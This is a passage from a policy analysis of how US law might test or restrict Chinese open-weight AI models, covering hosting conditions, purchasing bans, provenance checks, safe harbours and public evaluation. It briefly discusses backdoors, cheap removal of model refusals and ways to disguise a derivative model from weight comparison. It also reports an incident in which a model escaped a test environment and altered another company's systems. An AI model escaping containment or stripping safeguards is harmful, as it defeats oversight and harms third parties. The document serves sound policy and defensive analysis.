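The most serious objection in the case of open-weight models is that only American developers would comply. A 21-day wait is significant when DeepSeek replaces a model after five weeks. If Reflection or Nvidia had to wait and Moonshot did not, American buyers would have another reason to choose Moonshot. Hedlin (2026) warned in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States would cede the worldwide open-weight market to China unless it made safer open models a national priority.

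The bills differ in which companies they cover. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, praised the FRONTIER Act for covering only the handful of companies with the most powerful models. It would require audits only of companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI, so most start-ups would be exempt. Warner's bill has no minimum size, so a small American laboratory that published a model that was good at hacking would have the same duties as Google.

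A law that only American companies obeyed would still have some value, because defenders can learn from tests of closed American models what open-weight models will soon be able to do. The tests would not show which Chinese model will have those abilities or whether that model has other dangers, such as a hidden backdoor.

Opponents could also challenge a testing requirement in court as a restriction on speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption code, because the code was a form of speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to reconsider the case, and the government relaxed its rules. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. It is harder to argue that model weights are speech, since people can't read them as they read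 code, but a law that required approval before publication would be open to the same challenge. A duty to report test results, or a rule limited to companies that sell access to a model, would be easier to defend.

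## Conditions on cloud hosts, device makers and buyers

A developer in Beijing can ignore an American testing law, but Amazon, Apple and a defence contractor can't, so some policy analysts want to regulate the American companies that offer foreign models. A hosting condition would let a company sell access to a covered foreign model only after the model had gone through a recognised test. Many lawmakers would rather restrict what the government and its suppliers can buy.

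### How a hosting condition would work

Suppose Moonshot uploads a new model and an American host wants to offer it. The process might run as follows:

1. A recognised laboratory downloads the weights and tests them.
2. It publishes the results and enters the files' digital fingerprints in a public register. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. The host checks that its copy matches the register before listing the model.
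4. The host applies any safeguards the laboratory has asked for, such as a filter on hacking requests.
5. If a later test reveals a serious flaw, the laboratory suspends the entry and hosts stop selling access.

Moonshot would not have to cooperate, because the weights are already public. The laboratory could also modify the model to look for its worst behaviour, which it can't do through a developer's online service.

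Safeguard evaluations would be more useful for hosted models than for downloaded weights. Customers can use a hosted model only through the host's service, so they can't remove the service's filters unless the host lets them. A model that is good at hacking might therefore be acceptable on a well-protected service.

CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) proposed voluntary testing of models from foreign adversaries. NIST would write guidelines for testing these models for backdoors, political bias, weak safeguards, and vulnerability to jailbreaks and planted instructions, and hosts would publish their results before offering a model. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), which shares an author with the CNAS report, proposed that the Commerce Department later use the results to set binding limits under its power over foreign technology. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*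 called for requiring all models, including American ones, to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before they can be sold in the United States.

A hosting condition is still mainly a policy proposal. None of the three bills with detailed texts expressly includes one, although a court might read "provider" in Warner's bill to include hosts.

Hosts have done little of this testing voluntarily. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly said it tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight models, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

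A slow test could make the condition close to a ban. DeepSeek replaced its September model after about five weeks, so a test that took a month would approve each version just before the next one arrived. But testing can be faster than the publication dates suggest. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department at the time, gives a firsthand account of CAISI testing R1 within a week of its release. The Commerce Department then held the results for months. A hosting rule would therefore need a deadline for publishing results as well as one for testing.

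Agreeing on a pass mark would be harder. GLM-5.2 withstood all 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried, so the same author's claim that no Chinese model would come close to meeting a good standard is too sweeping for hijacking. No laboratory can prove that a large model has no backdoors, so a standard that required proof would exclude every model, including American ones. It could require particular scans instead.

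### Derivatives, updates and small hosts

No laboratory could fully test the more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face. A law could let derivatives with only minor changes inherit their base model's approval, but it would have to define which changes count as minor.

The European Commission uses computing power for a similar purpose. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties if its own training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Anysphere used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as went into Kimi K2.5, so Composer 2 would need its own test. But removing a model's refusals costs only a few thousand dollars and would fall far below that threshold. A better rule would require a short automated test of any derivative a host wants to list, and a full test after heavy retraining or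 any training on hacking or dangerous biology.

Updates need similar treatment, because even a small correction gives a file a new fingerprint that would not match the register. A quick comparison with the approved version would usually be enough to approve an update. Hosts also often quantise models themselves, and the register would need to include those versions.

Small hosts could comply cheaply if one laboratory's test of a model counted for every host. Exempting small hosts would be a mistake, because a router's customers can switch hosts without rewriting their software, and much of the traffic would move to the exempt hosts.

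Large hosts could also ask for the developer's own test results when they negotiate a licence. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

### App stores and preinstalled models

Congress has already regulated a foreign product through app stores. The 2024 TikTok law prohibited app stores and internet hosting companies from distributing or updating the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Penalties could reach $5,000 for each American user.

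A similar law could require developers to name the model their app uses, and app stores to check the fingerprint of any model packaged in the app. Stores would have more trouble checking apps that send requests to a server, because the developer can switch models there without changing the app.

Phone, computer and car makers also choose models for their customers. The smallest Qwen3 model has half a billion parameters, according to *Red Lines*, so its 4-bit version takes up about 250 megabytes and fits easily on a phone. BMW has agreed with Alibaba to put Qwen in cars it makes in China from 2026.

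Device makers are good candidates for regulation because they ship a limited number of versions and can often replace a model through a software update, which the developer of downloaded weights can't do. Most electronics that emit radio signals already need authorisation under Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules before sale, and since 2022 the commission has refused to authorise new Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment. Congress could add a model test at the same stage, though another agency would have to run it because the FCC's expertise is in communications.

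Models small enough for a phone are much less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a device test should focus on hijacking, privacy and unreliable answers.

### What these conditions would miss

| How an American uses the model | Would a hosting condition apply? |
|---|---|
| From a US host's or router's catalogue | Yes |
| By importing weights into a US company's managed service | Yes, if the law says so, because the company can check the fingerprint |
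| By running weights on rented processors | Difficult to enforce, because the cloud company may not know what the customer is running |
| By downloading the weights to their own machine | No |
| Through a host abroad | No, unless the law also restricts connections to foreign hosts |
| As a renamed derivative | Only if someone traces its origin |

Commerce could bar American companies from sending requests to Chinese services, as *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggested. But neither that ban nor a hosting condition would affect a foreign agency or criminal group with its own computers. A hosting condition would therefore protect a host's customers much better than it would protect the people those groups attack. It could still stop some casual misuse of the largest models, which few people can run themselves.

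### Limits on federal agencies and contractors

The first proposed purchasing bans focused on DeepSeek. In February 2025 Representative Josh Gottheimer's office announced a bill to ban DeepSeek from federal employees' government devices (*Gottheimer, LaHood Introduce New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Americans from DeepSeek*, 2025). A Senate bill would have stopped contractors from using it to fulfil federal contracts (Senator Bill Cassidy's office, *Cassidy, Rosen Introduce Legislation to Protect Sensitive Federal Data from DeepSeek*, 2025).

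The No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025 was broader. According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), a federal council would publish a list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the bill would restrict agencies' use of that AI.

Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 18 September 2026. It would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese open-weight models or using them on government systems, Mills reported. As described, the ban would cover open-weight Qwen models running on an American server, which an app ban might not. Taken literally, it would not cover Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which is closed.

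In a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 29 July, Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Intelligence Committee, proposed extending existing DeepSeek bans to more Chinese models and also barring contractors across the government from using them (Cotton, 2026). He was especially concerned that large defence contractors write software for the Pentagon using Cursor, which has offered a model built on Kimi.

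The letter did not specify whether the ban would cover only a contractor's federal work. A 2018 law bars agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, and also from contracting with companies that use it in important systems, even if that use is unrelated to the federal contract. If Congress copied the second restriction, an airline that sold tickets to the government might have to stop using Qwen to answer passengers' questions.

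Cotton argued that "auditing produces limited assurances", and the research on backdoors supports this. But the argument applies equally to a French model or a volunteer's version of an American one. A contractor also has little reason to test a Chinese model if no result could make it acceptable.

One of the House chairmen's 12 recommendations, Smalley reported, was to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The infrastructure restriction would affect private companies such as electricity suppliers, so regulators would have to define "sensitive". The term clearly covers controlling a power station but probably not answering questions about bills. Security teams might also need an exception, since Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate its July break-in after closed models refused to help.

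### Records of what is inside a product

The chairmen also recommended an AI bill of materials and a provenance standard, which would set out how to record where a model came from. Software companies already use bills of materials to list the components in their programs, and two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for AI models. For Composer 2, the record would list Kimi K2.5, its exact version, its developer Moonshot, and Anysphere's further training. If a laboratory later found a flaw in that version of Kimi, Anysphere's customers could check whether it affected them.

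The Pentagon could make such records a condition of its contracts. An amendment to the 2025 defence bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), would have required companies seeking contracts involving machine learning to certify information about their AI data sources. A supplier that knowingly gave the government false information to win a contract could face heavy penalties under existing fraud law.

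The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to a Reuters report carried in ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials hoped to discourage use of the models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. In November it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. A bill in Congress would publicise the risks of Chinese models and promote American ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

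*Test, Standardize, Restrict* called labels meaningless without good public evaluations. A label that reads only "Chinese" reveals little about a model's safety, but it would help a customer whose employer bans Chinese models. With a detailed record, companies could also work out which published warnings apply to them.

### How to check where a model came from

| Check | What the checker needs | What it can show | What can defeat it |
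|---|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprint | Both files | The files are identical | Any change, even a harmless one |
| Digital signature | The file and the developer's public key | The developer approved this exact file | Someone removes the signature or changes the file |
| Comparison of weights | Both sets of weights | One model was probably built from the other | The new model learned from the old one's answers instead of starting with its weights |
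| Comparison of behaviour | Access to both models | The models share some habits, or split text into tokens the same way | Further training, or different developers using the same method of splitting text |

Comparing weights is the best way to identify a renamed derivative. Developers usually start training from random numbers, so the matching weights of two separately trained models should be almost unrelated. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the typical correlation produced by chance is about

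1 ÷ √(4,096 × 4,096) ≈ 0.00024

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the correlation between a derivative's weights and its base's is often close to 1. Even a correlation of 0.01 would be about 40 times the typical chance value and would strongly suggest a shared origin. A merged model such as Chimera can match more than one parent.

Someone could disguise a derivative model by rearranging its internal units without changing its answers. A simple comparison of weights would then fail, though a checker can search for the arrangement that restores the match. Distillation, which trains a new model on an old one's answers, is harder to detect because the new model doesn't need to contain any of the old one's weights. Asking a model its name is also unreliable, because a model trained on Claude's answers may say that it is Claude.

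A checker can often trace an ordinary derivative to its base model with confidence if the weights of both are available. Customers of Composer 2 can't see its weights, so they would need either an honest record from Anysphere or an auditor with access to the files.

Even an accurate record doesn't show that a model is safe, because a file from a known developer can still contain harmful code or a backdoor. War on the Rocks reported that by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had flagged more than 352,000 files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face as suspicious, though suspicious files are not necessarily malicious.

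### Free speech

Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher quoted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* (2026), said a ban on Chinese models could raise First Amendment issues. Moonshot would have a weak claim, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. American hosts and users do have such rights, including a right to receive foreign publications. In 1965 the court struck down a law under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad, including a copy of the *Peking Review*, unless the addressee asked for it.

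A hosting condition would restrict less speech than a ban on publishing or downloading weights, because anyone could still obtain the files. The president's emergency powers are limited by an exception for informational materials, but Congress could avoid that exception by passing a separate law, as it did for TikTok.

The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, mainly because China could collect data on about 170 million American users. That reasoning is harder to apply to a model on an American server, which does not have to send data to China. The government would need evidence of another danger, such as insecure code or weak resistance to hijacking, and published tests could provide it.

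A requirement on how models answer political questions would be the hardest to defend, because officials would be deciding which views a company could sell. Officials could publish the results of tests for political bias, as CAISI has done, without making hosting depend on those results.

Purchasing bans have fared better in court. Huawei argued that the 2018 law punished it without a trial, and a federal judge in Texas rejected the claim in 2020. A purchasing ban that named DeepSeek or Moonshot would probably survive a similar challenge.

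### Costs and displacement

In July, 179 AI companies signed a letter asking the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them, according to *Regulate, Don't Ban*. In the letter, the companies asked for continued access to models already available worldwide, "with proportionate safeguards". Those safeguards could include testing, though the signatories might disagree about which tests are proportionate.

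The burden on a start-up would depend on how the rule was introduced. If hosts could keep their existing models while laboratories tested new ones, most customers would get the latest version a few weeks late. If hosts had to remove every untested model on the same day, a company that had built its product on one would need to replace that model or run it privately. University researchers need an exemption, since a model's possible danger is often their reason for studying it.

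Stricter rules could also push customers to hosts abroad or to their own machines. A similar objection arose in 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. A critic quoted in ITPro's *US proposes new 'know-your-customer' restrictions on cloud providers* warned that people might move to data centres outside the United States.

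If customers moved open-weight models from American hosts to private servers, there would be less evidence of use, because the traffic would no longer appear in the hosts' records. The hosts' filters would also no longer apply. Americans might then appear in official figures to have stopped using Chinese models when they had only moved them. Companies might also choose derivatives with less obvious origins.

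The displacement would probably be smaller for the largest models, which are expensive to run privately, than for small ones. It would probably also be smaller among companies whose customers demand careful security checks. A test that most models passed within two weeks would give companies much less reason to move than a ban would.

### Nationality or risk

Tech Policy Press's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* contrasted a boycott of Chinese models, which would be hard to enforce, with testing all providers' models before deployment. *Regulate, Don't Ban* called it protectionism to treat Chinese open-weight models as too risky and American ones as safe. Anthropic did not sign the companies' letter and competes with cheap Chinese models, but it too has supported "requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed".

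Nationality is attractive as a legal test because officials can usually establish it quickly and Commerce's existing power depends on it. It also bears somewhat on risk, since Beijing has more power over Alibaba than over Mistral. But it works badly for models of mixed origin. TNG, a German company, made Chimera by combining Chinese models, and Thinking Machines trained its American Inkling models on data generated by a Chinese model. A nationality rule could also cover a harmless Alibaba model that runs on a phone and miss an American model stripped of its safeguards.

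A fairer rule would require testing for any sufficiently capable model that a host wanted to offer, wherever it came from. Officials could then add checks, such as a closer search for backdoors, for models whose developers a hostile government could pressure. This would take more testing than a rule limited to Chinese models, but it would cover more of the danger.

### Retaliation

China could retaliate against restrictions on its models, though perhaps not through AI. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there, so Beijing has little of their business to take away. It has other ways to apply pressure. During a trade dispute with Washington in 2025, it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons.

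*Regulate, Don't Ban* replied that China already requires both American and Chinese developers to pass its checks before offering a model to the Chinese public. The comparison better supports an American rule for all developers than one aimed only at China. It is also inexact, because China's checks mostly concern the content of a model's output.

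## Incentives and public support for testing

Hosting conditions and purchasing bans threaten companies with the loss of customers. Other proposals would pay for testing with public money or reward companies that test. These raise fewer constitutional problems than compulsory tests, but rewards only influence companies that want them.

### Fast public evaluation

CAISI can download and test any open-weight model without Beijing's cooperation. In May 2025, the chairman and the top Democrat of the House China Committee (2025) asked the Commerce Department to have CAISI's predecessor assess the most advanced Chinese models. CAISI published its first such report four months later and had published five by August 2026, according to Just Security. The House chairmen now want systematic evaluation, which Smalley noted was one of the 12 recommendations in their November report.

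The five reports covered models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, but not Alibaba's widely used Qwen. Testing the most capable new model is a sensible way to track the frontier, but buyers need results for the models they run.

CAISI has little money for a wider testing programme. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal year 2024, while Britain had given £100 million the year before to the task force that became UK AISI. No statute establishes CAISI, so a future commerce secretary could close it. The Commerce Department created the predecessor in 2023 and renamed it in 2025.

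Two proposals from June 2026 would give the centre a legal basis. One is the AI Security and Innovation Act, whose text is in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The other, which Cybersecurity Dive described, is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft by Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
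|---|---|---|
| Money | $20 million a year | $300 million over three years |
| Experts paid above normal government rates | Up to 15 | Yes |
| Role in private audits | None | Licenses the auditors of large American developers |

The House Science Committee approved the first bill 29 to 0. The bill would let the centre test models from foreign adversaries but give it no power to regulate, and it would expire after five years. The 15 experts could earn as much as the vice president, a little under $300,000, still far less than leading AI companies pay.

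If eight foreign developers each released one major model a quarter, the centre would have a new model to test about every 11 days. A budget of $20 million would provide at most $625,000 per model. That is probably enough to remove a model's refusals and repeat the automated tests, but OpenAI's worst-case study assumed an attacker with at least $1 million for computing alone. The larger budget would provide about $3.1 million per model.

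Testing capacity would also matter if tests were mandatory. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require a CAISI test but let developers release their models if CAISI missed its deadline. It concluded that the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's ability to keep up with testing.

The centre would also need a duty to publish its results. H.R. 9363 leaves publication to the director's discretion, and the Commerce Department held back its results on DeepSeek's R1 for months. Two deadlines would be more realistic than one, with a rough check due within CNAS's proposed 72 hours and a full report some weeks later. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CNAS proposals, says that CNAS also wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to issue alerts and a new centre to share information about AI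 threats. Alerts would reach companies that do not read NIST reports.

### Ratings for buyers and insurers

Few purchasing managers will read a long technical evaluation, so a laboratory could condense its results into ratings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, does this for new cars based on crash tests. When it added a harder test in 2012, many popular cars did badly, and manufacturers redesigned them though no law required it.

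Insurers could use AI ratings to set premiums. Suppose a hijacked AI customer service agent would cost a company $2 million, and switching to a better-rated model would cut the yearly chance of a hijacking from 3% to 1%. The expected saving is $40,000 a year, so an insurer could offer a discount of up to that amount. The company would not pay $100,000 for its own test to get that discount, but a public rating would spread the cost of one test over thousands of customers.

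Lower premiums can reward a company for testing AI models only if its insurance covers AI losses. In 2025, several large American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* objected that a federal test of an open-weight model could become obsolete within days and still give users "a misleading government-approved glow". This is a real danger if the rating is a single grade for "Kimi" as a whole. A rating tied to one file's digital fingerprint, with a date and a list of what the laboratory tested, would mislead fewer people, though a buyer would still learn little from it about a heavily retrained derivative.

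Ratings should also separate danger to the user from danger to other people, since a criminal might choose a model because of its high hacking score.

It's uncertain whether a Chinese developer would change a model to improve an American rating. DeepSeek added safety results to its R1 paper after questions from *Nature*'s reviewers, so it has responded to outside scrutiny when it wanted something in return. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than the DeepSeek models CAISI had criticised nine months earlier, but no public evidence links the improvement to that criticism. Chinese developers could dismiss a poor rating from the Commerce Department as political more easily than one from an independent laboratory that graded American models in the same way.

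### Safe harbours

Testing a model can increase a host's legal risk. If the host finds a serious flaw and lists the model anyway, an injured customer's lawyers can use the test results to show that the host knew about it. A host that never tested the model has no such record, although a court might still find it careless.

A safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions, could reverse that incentive. Ohio passed one for data breaches in 2018, giving companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard a defence in lawsuits over a breach. A similar law for AI could protect hosts that ran recognised tests, published the results and acted on serious findings.

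If testing earns a company legal protection, it could pass an easy test and escape responsibility for serious harm. The Institute for Security and Technology treated liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for the framework it reviewed. A defence like Ohio's is safer than full immunity because a court can still examine whether the company met the conditions.

American hosts would probably welcome this protection, but it would mean much less to Moonshot or DeepSeek, which have little to fear from American courts.

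The Manhattan Institute has proposed a safe harbour from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Just Security reported that company lawyers don't let researchers contact their counterparts at rival companies about security because the law is too unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Lawfare suggested that fear of regulators might be the reason. Felstead (2025) surveyed reforms that could more clearly allow companies to test models together and share safety information.

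The Manhattan Institute's plan would let companies cooperate on safety and on countering distillation if they also released capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The schedule would help outside developers plan, and the evaluation could stop a risky model before it is published.

These conditions could conflict. A company that is due to publish a model in June has a reason to choose a lenient evaluator in May. The plan's effectiveness would therefore depend heavily on who picks the evaluator and whether a company keeps its protection when a model fails. The plan offers Chinese developers no incentive to test their models, but it could give American buyers more tested models to choose from.

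An open letter from March 2024, signed by over 350 researchers and advocates, called for a safe harbour to protect outside evaluators of AI systems, according to Stanford HAI. Testers need this protection most for closed models, because the company can close their accounts. For open-weight models, it would help mainly while a developer such as Moonshot is selling access but has not yet published the weights.

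### Government contracts and early listings

The federal government could make testing a condition of selling to it. It already does something similar for cloud security through the FedRAMP programme, and companies spend months getting approval because government contracts are valuable. For AI, an agency could accept only models whose developer or host had published recognised test results.

This could influence Mistral and American hosts. It would not influence Chinese developers whose models are banned whatever a test finds.

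A US host could offer to list a foreign developer's model on launch day if the developer lets a recognised laboratory test it three weeks earlier. The testing could take place on the developer's own servers so that the weights could not leak. Moonshot has some reason to accept, because its licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosts to reach an agreement with it, and an earlier listing could bring in money sooner. DeepSeek would gain only attention and users, because its MIT licence entitles it to nothing from hosts.

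But hosts already list new models within days, so a launch-day listing would save a developer little time. The offer would be valuable only if hosts delayed listing untested models, which would require a hosting condition or an agreement among the large hosts. Such an agreement might raise antitrust questions.

H.R. 9363 would make the arrangement harder for CAISI because it provides for voluntary testing agreements only with organisations outside foreign adversary countries. CAISI could therefore test Kimi after Moonshot published it, but the bill offers no process for Moonshot to submit it earlier. UK AISI or a private laboratory would have to do the testing before release.

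The closest Chinese example is Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3. Zhipu gave its security partners early access without getting a listing on a US platform in return, which suggests that at least one Beijing developer sees some benefit in early testing.

### Support for American open-weight models

Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, sponsors the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 27 August. A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee approved it on 1 September, according to his office's *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The next step was a vote in the full committee.

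The bill would direct the Commerce Department to find out what stops people from using American open models and to help remove those barriers. The department would also have to assess leading models from foreign adversaries for censorship, weak safeguards, risks to data and supply chains, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would publish the findings and compare the foreign models with American ones on adoption, cost, capability and performance.

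As Evans's office describes it, that comparison does not include safety. A buyer could learn that a Chinese model had weak safeguards without learning whether the American alternative was any better. Applying the same risk tests to both models would fix this at modest extra cost.

Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) described the bill as a sign of "deep-seated anxiety in Washington". The House chairmen are open about the competitive motive in their report, where the first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". They want to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and have agencies use the resulting models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Public money has already gone to such work. In August 2025 the National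 Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to open models from Ai2, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle.

Another reason to support American models, unrelated to testing, is that American companies that depend on Chinese ones could be left with ageing versions. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not remain free to download.

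If a model's supplier is American, CAISI could get the weights and test them before publication, question the people who trained the model, and examine its training records. That access offers the best chance of catching a backdoor. OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested their open-weight models before release, and SmarterX describes Thinking Machines' policy as starting with monitored access and widening it only when the evidence supports it.

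But nothing requires other American developers to do the same. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that the administration may have left open-weight models out of its voluntary review, the main federal programme for early testing, because it wants more American ones.

An incident at Meta shows why the exemption is risky. During a cybersecurity test, its closed Muse Spark 1.1 model reached the internet because of an outside testing company's configuration mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it put the model on sale. It planned to publish the weights of the next version, which Tech Policy Press argued needed testing at least as rigorous as the closed model's.

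Closed-model companies have an interest in this argument. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, thinks scrutiny of open models could become "regulatory capture", with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competition. Publicly funded tests would reduce that risk because small developers would not have to pay for them.

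A domestic substitute would therefore improve testing only if the government made testing a condition of its support. Federal computing time is a good place to attach that condition because developers want it. This would mainly benefit buyers, because criminals could still download Kimi. Their victims could even be worse off if a subsidised American model became the best hacking tool available for download. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in support of open weights argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. That is true, but it is still just as important to test the models first.

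### International testing

CAISI and UK AISI have worked together since 2024, when their governments signed an agreement on testing. That year they tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with the developers' help. They also tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before its weights were public, but this is weak evidence of Chinese cooperation because Moonshot was already selling access to the model. Joint work lets the two institutes share specialists and makes their results harder to dismiss as American trade policy.

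A Chinese developer might prefer to have its model tested by Britain or Singapore, because it would get a report to show foreign banks and governments without handing an unreleased model to the US Commerce Department. European law gives it a stronger reason to seek outside testing, since one good test could satisfy customers and help the developer meet the EU's requirement to evaluate the largest models.

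There are Chinese organisations to talk to. In February 2025, several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Zhipu's framework with Concordia AI recommends outside audits for the most capable open-weight models. This is only a recommendation, but no other Chinese developer has publicly gone as far.

Zhipu is difficult to work with because it is on the Entity List, so an American laboratory might need an export licence to send it unpublished test software. H.R. 9363 would let the US centre exchange information and staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in foreign adversary countries. Caution is justified because a detailed set of hacking tasks could also help a developer train a model to hack better. Testers could share methods for measuring refusals and hijacking while keeping the most dangerous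 tasks private.

Britain plans to seek a wider agreement when it chairs the G20 in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The United States, China and France belong to the G20, so the compact could involve the home governments of nearly every major open-weight developer.

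G20 agreements are not legally binding. China has signed similar texts before, including the declaration from Britain's first AI safety summit in 2023, and its developers kept publishing models with little evidence that they had tested them for dangerous capabilities. Moonshot would have a strong reason to follow the compact only if the Chinese government made it a domestic rule.

Beijing could fairly easily add tests of hacking and biological knowledge to the security assessments it already requires. The rule would also have to cover the weights developers upload, and foreign buyers would learn from the tests only if China let developers publish the results.
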